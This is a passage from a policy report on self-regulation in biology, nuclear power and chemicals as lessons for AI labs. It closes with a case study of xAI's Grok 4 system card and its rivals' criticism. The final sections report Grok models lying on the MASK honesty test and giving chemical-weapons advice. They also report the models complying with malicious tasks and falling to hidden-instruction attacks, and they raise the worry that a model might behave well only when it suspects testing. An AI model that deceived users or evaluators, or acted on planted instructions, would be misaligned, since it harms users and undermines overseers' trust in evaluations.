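Private persuasion was no longer enough once other laboratories learned to splice genes. By the summer of 1973 Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen and others had given bacteria a new gene for antibiotic resistance, and worried colleagues wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences. The academy turned to Berg, whose committee published an open letter in July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, for example inside bacteria. It acknowledged that the hazards were a matter of judgement and that the delay would hold up worthwhile research. Boyer and Cohen both signed the letter, although they led the field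 and had as much to lose by waiting as anyone.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that scientists universally observed the moratorium. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* says only that no violations are known. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so someone could have broken the moratorium in secret. But they would have gained little, because scientists earn credit for an experiment only by publishing it, and publication would have exposed the breach. The request was also easy to follow because it named the forbidden experiments and promised an international meeting early the next year to reconsider them.

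That meeting took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. About 150 scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict rules. On the day it ended, an NIH committee adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. Until then, scientists had relied on one another's word alone for about seven months. The final guidelines of July 1976 matched precautions to the danger of each experiment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers.

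Congress considered sixteen bills on the subject in the late 1970s and passed none. The NIH could enforce the guidelines without a statute because it funded the vast majority of the research and could withdraw the money. The scientists also knew that legislators might act if the guidelines failed.

The breaches that followed show how much enforcement depended on the funder. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that the NIH committee had approved but the agency's director had not yet certified. Ullrich had misunderstood the rule. In March, after his department chair talked to the NIH's deputy director, he destroyed the bacteria. He later repeated the work with a certified carrier. The laboratory's directors announced the result at a press conference in May without mentioning the breach,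 which a reporter at *Science* made public in September. Investigators took no further action, and the uncertified carrier turned out to be the safer of the two.

The one deliberate violation that Cook-Deegan records had heavier consequences. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. The NIH withheld $162,283 from one of his grants. Cline appealed, but a federal appeals board upheld the penalty (GAB, 1982). He also lost other grants early and resigned as chair of his department. Scientists sat on the committees that advised the NIH to punish him, but the NIH enforced the penalty by withholding government money.

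### H5N1 flu: a pause that ended after a year

In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. That December, a US government advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

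In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They later extended the pause, which lasted a year, and no one is known to have broken it. The signatories included leaders of the main laboratories in the field, and few others had the secure facilities for the work. As with recombinant DNA, anyone who carried on would have had to publish to get credit. They would also have risked their funding, since the NIH had paid for both original projects.

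The pause was less of a success than this suggests, because it required less of its signatories than the 1974 moratorium had. Both teams had already finished their main experiments, and the journals published the results in full in May and June 2012, after the advisory board changed its mind. When the researchers announced the pause, they defended the work as safe and important, and they wanted to use the time to explain the work's benefits. They were responding mostly to alarm outside their field, and few of them thought a colleague had done anything wrong.

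In January 2013, after one year, the researchers declared their pause over except in countries that had not yet decided on their rules. That exception covered the United States and US-funded laboratories abroad. The following month US health officials set out how they would decide which of these experiments to fund. Other scientists still thought the work too dangerous, but they had no means of stopping it. In October 2014 the US government suspended new funding for such experiments on flu and two other groups of viruses. The suspension lasted three years, until December 2017, with some exemptions.

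### He Jiankui: condemned after the event

By 2018 scientists also had a norm against starting pregnancies with gene-edited embryos. *Trust in Science* points out that this norm developed much as the Asilomar norms had, through informal talks, a published call for a ban and then a larger conference. The organisers of that conference, held in Washington in December 2015, declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement. Chinese guidelines from 2003 also prohibited the practice, but with little penalty for violations.

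In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several scientists in the United States had known of his plans. Matthew Porteus of Stanford said afterwards that early that year he had told He the idea was reckless. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April. Mello replied that he disapproved, but he remained an adviser until after the news broke, and neither he nor Porteus spoke out publicly before then.

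Their silence is a case of second-order free riding, though not necessarily a cynical one. Speaking out meant betraying a confidence and accusing a colleague, perhaps wrongly, and no organisation was responsible for receiving such warnings. Each person who knew could also assume that private disapproval would be enough. It had been enough when Pollack telephoned Berg, but Berg had doubts of his own, and He Jiankui was convinced that he was right.

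The standard was also less clear than it looked. A 2017 report by the US National Academies had said that clinical trials of embryo editing might become permissible under strict conditions, and He Jiankui cited it to support his project. The threat of sanctions cannot deter someone who doesn't expect them, and he evidently expected admiration, since he had hired a publicist and recorded videos for the announcement.

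More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement against He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment within about a day of the news. His university dismissed him in January 2019, after provincial investigators found that he had raised his own money and evaded oversight. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. His peers' disapproval probably encouraged the authorities to act, and the sentence may well have deterred others, but both came too late to protect the twins.

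### Companies without grants or journals

Some of this experience applies directly to frontier labs. Like gene splicing in 1974, the most advanced AI development involves few enough people that its leaders can telephone one another, and a call before a training run causes much less trouble than a public dispute after it. Judging by the moratorium, a request to rivals should list specific activities to avoid, set a date for reconsidering them and carry the signatures of those who are furthest ahead. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" does none of these things. The He Jiankui case shows that private disapproval may not stop someone who is already committed.

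AI companies can more easily benefit from breaking a safety norm without being exposed. A biologist who broke the moratorium had to publish the work to benefit from it, which revealed the violation. A company can sell access to a model without publishing how it trained or tested it, and can use a model internally without telling anyone that it exists. The company is therefore less likely to be caught. It also has more to gain, since a year's delay loses a biologist some credit but may lose a company billions of dollars in sales.

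Scientists also have unusual power over one another's livelihoods. They review one another's papers and grant applications and sit on hiring committees, so a scientist with a bad reputation among colleagues soon has trouble getting published, funded or hired. An AI lab's income comes from customers and investors, who may not know or care what rival researchers think of it. Its staff do care about their standing in the field, which gives rivals some influence, but executives can make decisions that their researchers dislike.

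Most of all, the labs have no equivalent of the NIH. The agency's DNA guidelines covered all such research at any institution that took its money, whoever had paid for the experiment, which is why they applied to Cline's work abroad. They did not cover companies that took no NIH money. Cook-Deegan describes how research on in vitro fertilisation continued in private centres, funded by patients' fees and donations, when the US government refused to fund it from 1980 onwards. By 1988, Congress's technology office was warning that the government had given up its most direct means of preventing unacceptable practices.

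## What happened when other hazardous industries policed themselves?

Companies in some hazardous industries have set up organisations to police one another. They have no funder to answer to, unlike biologists, who could lose a federal grant for breaking the rules on recombinant DNA. American nuclear power is the best-known success, while self-policing has worked much less well in the American chemical industry. Each industry acted after a disaster at one company made the public afraid of the whole industry.

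### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities that ran the country's other reactors feared that one more accident could put them all out of business, and that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) quotes INPO's founding chairman as saying that each licence holder was a hostage of every other. The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires the owners of every reactor to help compensate the victims of a serious accident at any one of them. Devanney, a blogger and fierce critic of government nuclear regulation, argues that this made the plants one another's insurers.

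INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff on loan from other utilities. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work, then grade the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO shows the grades to the heads of the other nuclear utilities but doesn't publish them. These executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The head of a utility with a failing plant therefore has to face peers who know about it and could suffer for it. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the magazine that he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors and knew less about its coal-fired units.

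A poor grade also costs money. James Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO from 2005 to 2012, lists insurance rates among the reasons INPO works, along with tough language and pressure from the rest of the industry. The utilities' insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, has made access to INPO's reports a condition of coverage. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can go further and order a reactor to shut down.

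The utilities pay for INPO and their chief executives sit on its board, so it could easily have ended up protecting them. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place says the executives expect it to be demanding. But Wallace, a former nuclear executive, says some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years. The industry responded with a review that gave INPO more power.

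### The sleeping operators of Peach Bottom

INPO's pressure failed for more than two years at the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a confidential letter to the company's board in January 1988, and a senior company executive forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear evidence that the plant's performance was declining, and they told the company's two top executives. A year later they gave it the lowest grade, 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The managers reacted defensively. Pate wrote again, sent a team to check on progress and met the two executives privately in April 1986, after operators had mishandled the reactor's control rods. The NRC was also unhappy, and its chairman met the chief executive that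 November. By then INPO had raised the grade to 4.

Late in 1986 the company assigned six engineers from General Electric to the control-room shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to management and, when that had no effect, went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators were sleeping on duty. Witnesses later told company investigators about video games, rubber-band fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

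INPO had identified the weak management early, but its inspectors had not uncovered the sleeping, and its private warnings had not made the company fix the underlying problem. It took whistleblowers and a regulator with legal powers to expose the sleeping and force the company to act. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That was about 200 times the $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had ever imposed.

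INPO became more forceful once the plant was shut. It returned Peach Bottom to grade 5 in September 1987, and Pate wrote to the board that the company had punished the operators but held no one at headquarters accountable. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. By the time the company briefed the NRC on restarting the plant, it had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette. Pate's letter may have helped bring about this change, but the company was also losing money every day the reactors were idle.

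### How much of the credit belongs to INPO?

No American reactor has had an accident like Three Mile Island since 1979, and Rees considers INPO a striking success. But INPO's contribution is hard to prove, partly because the NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that nearly every company in a concentrated industry tends to join such programmes at once, which leaves no comparison group.

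INPO's advice also often pays for itself. Place told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Utilities therefore have a commercial reason to follow advice that prevents shutdowns, so their compliance is only partly evidence that peers can enforce a costly norm.

Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but newer companies have been less willing to join. Of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Others said they might join later, and INPO was in talks with several developers outside the programme. An adviser to one start-up, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee small reactors. The NRC's chairman, meanwhile, was citing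 the industry's strong safety culture as a reason to inspect plants less. If the NRC relies more on INPO while new companies stay outside it, INPO will have less legal force behind it and cover less of the industry.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed such codes where citizens and officials think an industry is unsafe or can't be trusted.

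The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it didn't tell companies how much pollution to cut. A company had to pursue "ongoing reduction" and could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members graded themselves each year and sent the results to the association, which had no outside inspectors and had never expelled a member for falling short. One of the association's board members described the approach as persuasion with no threat of punishment behind it.

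King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members' pollution fell faster than other companies'. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that factories must report to the federal Toxics Release Inventory. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than this got a worse score.

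Dirtier companies were more likely to be members from the start, as were larger and better-known ones. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where companies' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left in those years. They found no sign that the programme had helped its members, and only weak evidence that it had made them worse.

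The programme might instead have raised standards across the whole industry. In King and Lenox's company-level model, non-members' yearly rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher after 1990 than before, while members' was only about 2 points higher. Membership may have let companies look responsible while activists and officials turned their attention to non-members.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of the programme from the effect of the kind of company that joined it. They looked for factors that influenced a company's decision to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. If local rules forced Dow to clean up a factory in New Jersey, for instance, joining would become cheaper for Dow as a whole, but those rules would not make its factory in Louisiana cleaner. They also distrusted one of King and Lenox's measures of output,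 because a plant whose production had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

An early draft, which covered 2,735 plants, found that membership had no significant effect on average. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so this was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. The change between versions is a reason to treat the exact figure with caution, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

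### The industry's reply and the arrival of auditors

In 2002 a spokesman for the trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, told the Duke Chronicle that such findings were out of date (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). He said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to let outsiders verify their security measures. He also pointed out that a United Nations summit in Johannesburg had praised the programme.

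The council did bring in outside certification, which it announced in 2002 and launched in 2005 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Members had until the end of 2007 to pass an audit of their headquarters and plants, and they have to renew the certificate every three years. By 2002, laws and regulations already covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so membership on the old terms added much less to what the law required than it once had.

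Certification seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions from members and non-members at 821 plants before and after 2005 and found no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. The auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, but the programme set no limit on emissions. An AI lab could pass the same kind of audit by following its own safety framework, however weak the framework was.

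The best evidence for the programme comes from two of its critics. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants in the period before certification began and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which was still worth $180 million a year in avoided losses.

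The same programme may therefore have prevented accidents while doing nothing for pollution, or making it worse. This is plausibly because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so managers want to learn how to prevent one. Routine pollution mostly harms other people, so managers need more pressure to reduce it.

King and Lenox draw on Rees to explain why INPO did better. It had fewer members, and they competed less because the government regulated their business. INPO could also turn to the NRC, which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Claims Journal reported that when the US government considered a similar body for offshore oil drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, the co-chairman of its inquiry said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation.

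### Do markets punish bad conduct?

A company that no regulator or trade association punishes could still lose customers and investors. Financial economists estimate these losses by measuring how far a company's stock market value falls when news of its misconduct breaks, then subtracting its fines, damages and other legal costs. The rest is mostly investors' estimate of lost future sales and higher borrowing costs.

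*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examined US companies that had broken environmental rules. Their share prices fell, but only by about as much as the legal penalties would cost, so there was little sign of a separate loss of reputation. Investors seem to have expected customers and suppliers to keep doing business with the companies.

The results for false accounts were very different. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued for misrepresenting their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the estimated loss of reputation was more than 7.5 times as large. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus another $3.08. Of that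 $3.08, 36 cents came from legal penalties and $2.71 from lost reputation.

The difference probably depends on who is harmed. A lender who learns that a company has falsified its accounts will charge it more or refuse to lend, out of self-interest. But someone who buys paint from a company that pollutes a distant river still gets good paint. The people who live by the river are harmed, but they may not be customers who could take their business elsewhere.

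This difference can determine whether misconduct is profitable. Suppose misconduct earns a company $30 million, and the company has an even chance of being caught and facing a $20 million legal penalty. If the victims are outsiders and the company loses only the penalty, the expected cost is $10 million, so the misconduct is profitable. If the company has deceived its own investors and also loses 7.5 times the penalty in reputation, it loses $170 million if caught. The expected cost is then $85 million, far more than the misconduct earns.

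AI labs can harm both their customers and people who have never dealt with them. Customers can leave a lab that leaks their data or sells them an unreliable model, but a hospital whose computers are attacked with a model's help may never have bought anything from the lab. Market pressure should therefore do more to improve reliability and privacy than to prevent catastrophic misuse, which is the main purpose of safety frameworks. Lying about safety could cost a lab more than being unsafe, because a false system card also deceives the customers and investors who relied on it.

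### The reputation commons

Companies can also lose money because of a competitor's actions. When outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones, they judge the whole industry by its worst member, and officials often write one set of rules for everyone. Economists and management scholars call this shared reputation a reputation commons, after the common pasture that any one farmer can ruin for the rest.

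In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King measured how accidents in the chemical industry affected share prices. They tracked 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents that injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000. The company responsible lost an average of 1% of its value. Other companies in the same line of business lost about 0.3% after a typical accident before the 1984 Bhopal disaster and about 1.1% after it. Once Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, had begun, their losses were negligible.

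Responsible Care seems to have protected the industry's reputation, even though studies of its members' pollution found no improvement. Barnett and King think openness was the reason. Members gave thousands of plant tours, talked to local officials about the risks and helped one another respond to emergencies, so an accident came as less of a shock. The association also spent millions on advertising. Barnett and King's models explained only 1–2% of the variation in share prices, which move for many reasons, but the pattern remained when they allowed for differences between companies and for fading memories of Bhopal.

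Companies that share a reputation can sometimes save it by improving their image, whereas fishermen who share a fishery can't save it that way. Fear of collective blame therefore gives an industry a reason to organise, but doesn't ensure that it will become safer. In the chemical industry, non-members could free ride on the programme because they gained as much as members when accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry.

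### Do AI labs share a reputation?

AI labs resemble these industries in some respects. Outsiders can't see much of a lab's safety work. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act apply to careful and careless developers alike, and a serious accident at one lab could bring stricter rules for all of them.

But regulators and customers can also single out one lab. Italy's data protection authority blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT for several weeks in 2023 while leaving competing chatbots alone. Customers unhappy with one lab can often switch to another, so a lab could profit from a rival's accident. A lab has a financial reason to help its rivals stay safe only if it would lose more from the tougher rules and general distrust after a rival's accident than it would gain from customers who switch.

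The share prices that Barnett and King studied reflected the difference between *c* and *w*, and after Bhopal *c* was clearly larger. Their method would be hard to apply to AI labs. Google and Meta, for example, have listed shares but earn most of their money from advertising, so a small effect would be lost among other news. For the utilities that founded INPO, *w* was close to zero, because most of them had a regional monopoly and could not take one another's customers. AI labs sell similar products to the same businesses, so a minor incident at one lab is more likely to help its competitors than to hurt them, but a disaster could easily hurt them more than it helps.

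AI labs may not recognize how much they depend on one another's safety until after a disaster, since INPO and Responsible Care both began only after one. Even then, the labs would lack much of what made INPO effective. Evaluators embedded in labs resemble INPO's inspectors, but the heads of rival labs do not meet to compare their labs' grades, no mutual insurer links the labs' costs, and antitrust law limits how far an industry body can punish its members.

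A shared reputation also changes how rivals criticise one another. INPO delivered its harshest judgements in private, because public alarm about one plant would have hurt every operator. A lab that publicly attacks a competitor's safety record probably expects to gain more from the comparison than it would lose from any wider distrust of AI companies.

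## Does public criticism from rivals change what a lab does?

Staff at AI labs have publicly criticised competitors' safety work several times since 2025. In the best-documented case, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic condemned xAI for releasing a model without a system card, and xAI published one about five weeks later. The timing suggests that the criticism worked, but xAI also had an overdue promise to keep, new European rules to follow and a Californian bill to prepare for, any of which could have led it to publish the card.

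### Grok 4 and the missing card

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, with Elon Musk telling viewers that it surpassed PhD level in every subject. According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), nobody in the hour-long demonstration mentioned what Grok had done the day before, when it posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI published no safety report with the new model. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called this "completely irresponsible" on X. Barak wrote that there was no system card and no information about tests for dangerous capabilities, and that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. Barak had hesitated to comment on a competitor but insisted that "it's not about competition", as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely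 Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called it "reckless" for xAI to release Grok 4 without publishing a safety report. He wanted to know which tests xAI had run and whether the results called for more safeguards (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether a safety report existed.

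xAI reacted much faster to faults that users could see for themselves. By 17 July it had apologised for the antisemitic posts. It had also admitted that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own, changed the model's instructions and published the changes. Anyone could catch Grok doing this by asking it a question, and the screenshots embarrassed the company. An untested model looks the same to a user as a tested one.

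### What xAI published in August

On 20 August, six weeks after the launch, xAI released a system card and a safety framework. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model beat human experts at finding mistakes in biology procedures (47% against 38%) and at solving practical problems in virology (60% against 22%). xAI still rated the risk of misuse as low because of its safeguards, which included filters that block questions about biological and chemical weapons and a system prompt (instructions the model receives before each conversation).

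The card covers most of what Barak had complained about, but it does not state whether xAI ran the tests before the launch, the point on which Marks and Hendrycks disagreed.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK.

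MASK measures whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. In one of its 1,000 questions, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester also asks the model the same question without the marketing role. If the model answers yes to the tourist and no to the tester, the first answer counts as a lie.

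*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that the framework's test for lying has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The test shows whether a model will lie when given a reason to, but the greater worry is a model that has its own aims and behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

The 50% limit was also more lenient than it sounds. xAI calculates honesty as 1 − *P*(lie), so a model that dodges a question scores the same as one that tells the truth. Grok 2, an earlier model, lied in 63% of cases, dodged in 23% and told the truth in 14%, so xAI's formula would give it an honesty score of 37%.

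The framework also gave xAI a lot of discretion, because it allowed releases whose expected benefits outweighed the risks a benchmark had identified. xAI said its security was good enough to stop a motivated criminal group from stealing its models, but offered no evidence. The blog post called this claim "not credible".

Grok 4's safeguards did improve that summer. According to the post, the model still answered a request for nerve agent instructions about a week after the card came out, but then began to refuse. The change was modest because a determined user might still get around the filters, but it reduced the risk in a way that publishing a document could not.

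### Did the criticism cause the change?

xAI had promised a framework long before Barak and Marks complained. Under the Seoul commitments, it was due by the summit in France in February 2025. That month xAI released xAI's draft framework (2025), which applied only to future models "not currently in development", and promised an updated version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, criticised the draft's gaps in May, as *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* reported. The full version arrived about three months late.

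European rules are another possible explanation. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. At the end of July, xAI had said it would sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Companies that sign the chapter are expected to produce a safety framework and a report on each of their most advanced models, and xAI published both kinds of document on the same day. It also noted in the Grok 4 model card that the model was available to customers "including in the EU".

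California's legislature was also debating SB 53 that summer. A company that expected the bill to pass knew it would soon have to publish a framework and report on its new models anyway.

The dates of xAI's frameworks fit these official pressures closely:

| Version of xAI's framework | Official date nearby |
|---|---|
| Draft, February 2025 | Summit in France, February 2025 |
| First full version, 20 August 2025 | EU duties begin, 2 August 2025 |
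| Revision, 30 December 2025 | SB 53 takes effect, 1 January 2026 |
| Revision, 30 June 2026 | EU enforcement begins, 2 August 2026 |

One match could be a coincidence, since official dates are frequent, but four are harder to explain that way. xAI also refers to the rules directly in both revisions. In the December 2025 version, xAI (2025) states that the framework complies with the Californian law, and in the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) takes its risk categories from the EU code. Criticism from rivals preceded only one of the four versions.

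The evidence for peer pressure is stronger in the case of the system card. xAI had released earlier versions of Grok without publishing any safety tests, and no American law yet required a card. The AI Act gave models already on the European market until August 2027 to comply. xAI could therefore have waited until its next model to publish a card, but it went back and wrote one for the model that Barak and Marks had criticised.

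The effect of the rivals' criticism is difficult to separate from that of the press coverage. The two researchers gave an expert judgement, which reporters brought to customers and officials. TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI* reported their complaints alongside weeks of scandal at the company. Far fewer people would have listened if Grok had not called itself MechaHitler a week earlier. In this respect, the episode resembles the experiments by Masclet and colleagues, in which disapproval worked only when several people expressed it at once.

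Judging from timing alone, the criticism probably sped up the card's release and may be why Grok 4 got one at all, but it probably had little effect on the framework.

Even if the criticism did lead xAI to publish the model card, it enforced a norm that is easy to follow, and Grok 4 stayed on sale throughout the six weeks. The episode therefore gives little reason to expect that criticism could make a lab delay a release or withdraw a model.

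### What xAI did with its later models

xAI did not go back to releasing its models without cards. By August 2026 it had published cards for at least six more, but it soon broke the limit it had set for itself. According to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days after the framework, the new coding model lied in 71.9% of cases on MASK. The limit was 50%. xAI released the model anyway, on the grounds that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. The card does not mention the limit.

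Anyone could detect this breach by comparing two public documents. The AI Lab Watch post pointed it out, but xAI had not replied a week after the post appeared, and its December framework kept the same 50% limit. The standard was clear and a breach was almost certain to be detected, but no sanction was strong enough to change what xAI did.

The scores in later cards look much better, partly because xAI changed the test:

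| Model | Date of card | Rate of lying | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% and 46% (two versions) | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | "MASK-Rectified" |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9% | "MASK-Rectified" |

The corrected test no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is reasonable, because a model pretending to work for a zoo isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. But readers can't tell from the 2026 scores how much more honest the models became. By the time xAI published the card for Grok 4.5, it had also dropped the 50% limit from its framework.

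Some of the later cards improved on the first. In the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI admitted that it had mistakenly tested refusals only in English for its earlier cards, although it had described the tests as covering several languages. No rival could have found this error from outside. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that xAI tested the model before releasing it, which the Grok 4 card had left unclear. For the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI let outside evaluators test an early version of the model for deception, and it searched for harmful behaviour with a tool based on one of Anthropic's.

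Better reporting did not always mean a safer model. Grok 4.20 went along with 30% of malicious tasks on a test called AgentHarm, compared with 14% for Grok 4. Attackers who hid instructions in the material the model was reading succeeded 33% of the time with Grok 4.20, up from 2% with Grok 4. xAI may have changed how it ran these tests between the two system cards, but the published figures don't support the idea that publishing cards made the models harder to misuse. In January 2026, the non-profit Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", citing poor age checks and failures of content moderation. These problems mostly fall outside the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks address, but a customer might well expect a system card to warn of them.

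The cards also became partly advertisements. xAI wrote that the main purpose of its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) was to set out the model's capabilities. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has about 20 pages on coding, office work, engineering and search, and about 11 on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The Grok 4.5 card may also have been late. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the model's launch on 8 July 2026, but the card is dated 14 July, and SB 53 requires a developer to publish its risk summaries by the day of release. xAI would have met that deadline only if it had already published the summaries in some other form.

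This resembles Responsible Care, where chemical companies could meet a vague requirement in whatever way suited them. Barak and Marks had complained that a document was missing, and a company can answer that complaint by publishing almost any document. A more demanding norm would specify what a card must contain, and rivals would have to keep criticising poor cards long after the scandal had faded.

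### Lapses at the critics' own labs

OpenAI and Google also had weak records on safety reporting when the dispute over Grok 4 began. According to *OpenAI & Anthropic Researchers Criticize XAI Safety Culture*, OpenAI had published no system card for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model, and Google had taken several months to publish a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI's argument had some basis, since the 2023 White House commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. But if each company decides which of its own models count as frontier models, it can release a widely used product without a card and say that the norm never applied.

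Marks acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had problems with their release practices, but argued that they at least tested their models and wrote up the findings. It is fair to distinguish a late report from no report, though GPT-4.1 doesn't fit that distinction well. The admission made Marks's criticism harder to dismiss, because xAI could not accuse Marks of leaving those problems out.

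Google's delayed report and xAI's card both came out after public criticism. xAI's card is better evidence that outside pressure worked, because xAI had no habit of publishing such reports. Google already produced them regularly and might have finished this one anyway.

OpenAI's staff have criticised Anthropic too. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that Anthropic's tests were not good enough to rule out that its model could do AI research by itself. Anthropic's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for a model with that ability. Brown could make this argument only because Anthropic had described its tests and what it concluded from them, so its openness made it easier to criticise.

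But criticism of this kind can do more good than a complaint about a missing card. Brown was asking whether the evidence supported a safety decision. A researcher at a rival lab is unusually well qualified to judge that, because the lab is one of the few companies that have built similar models and run similar tests.

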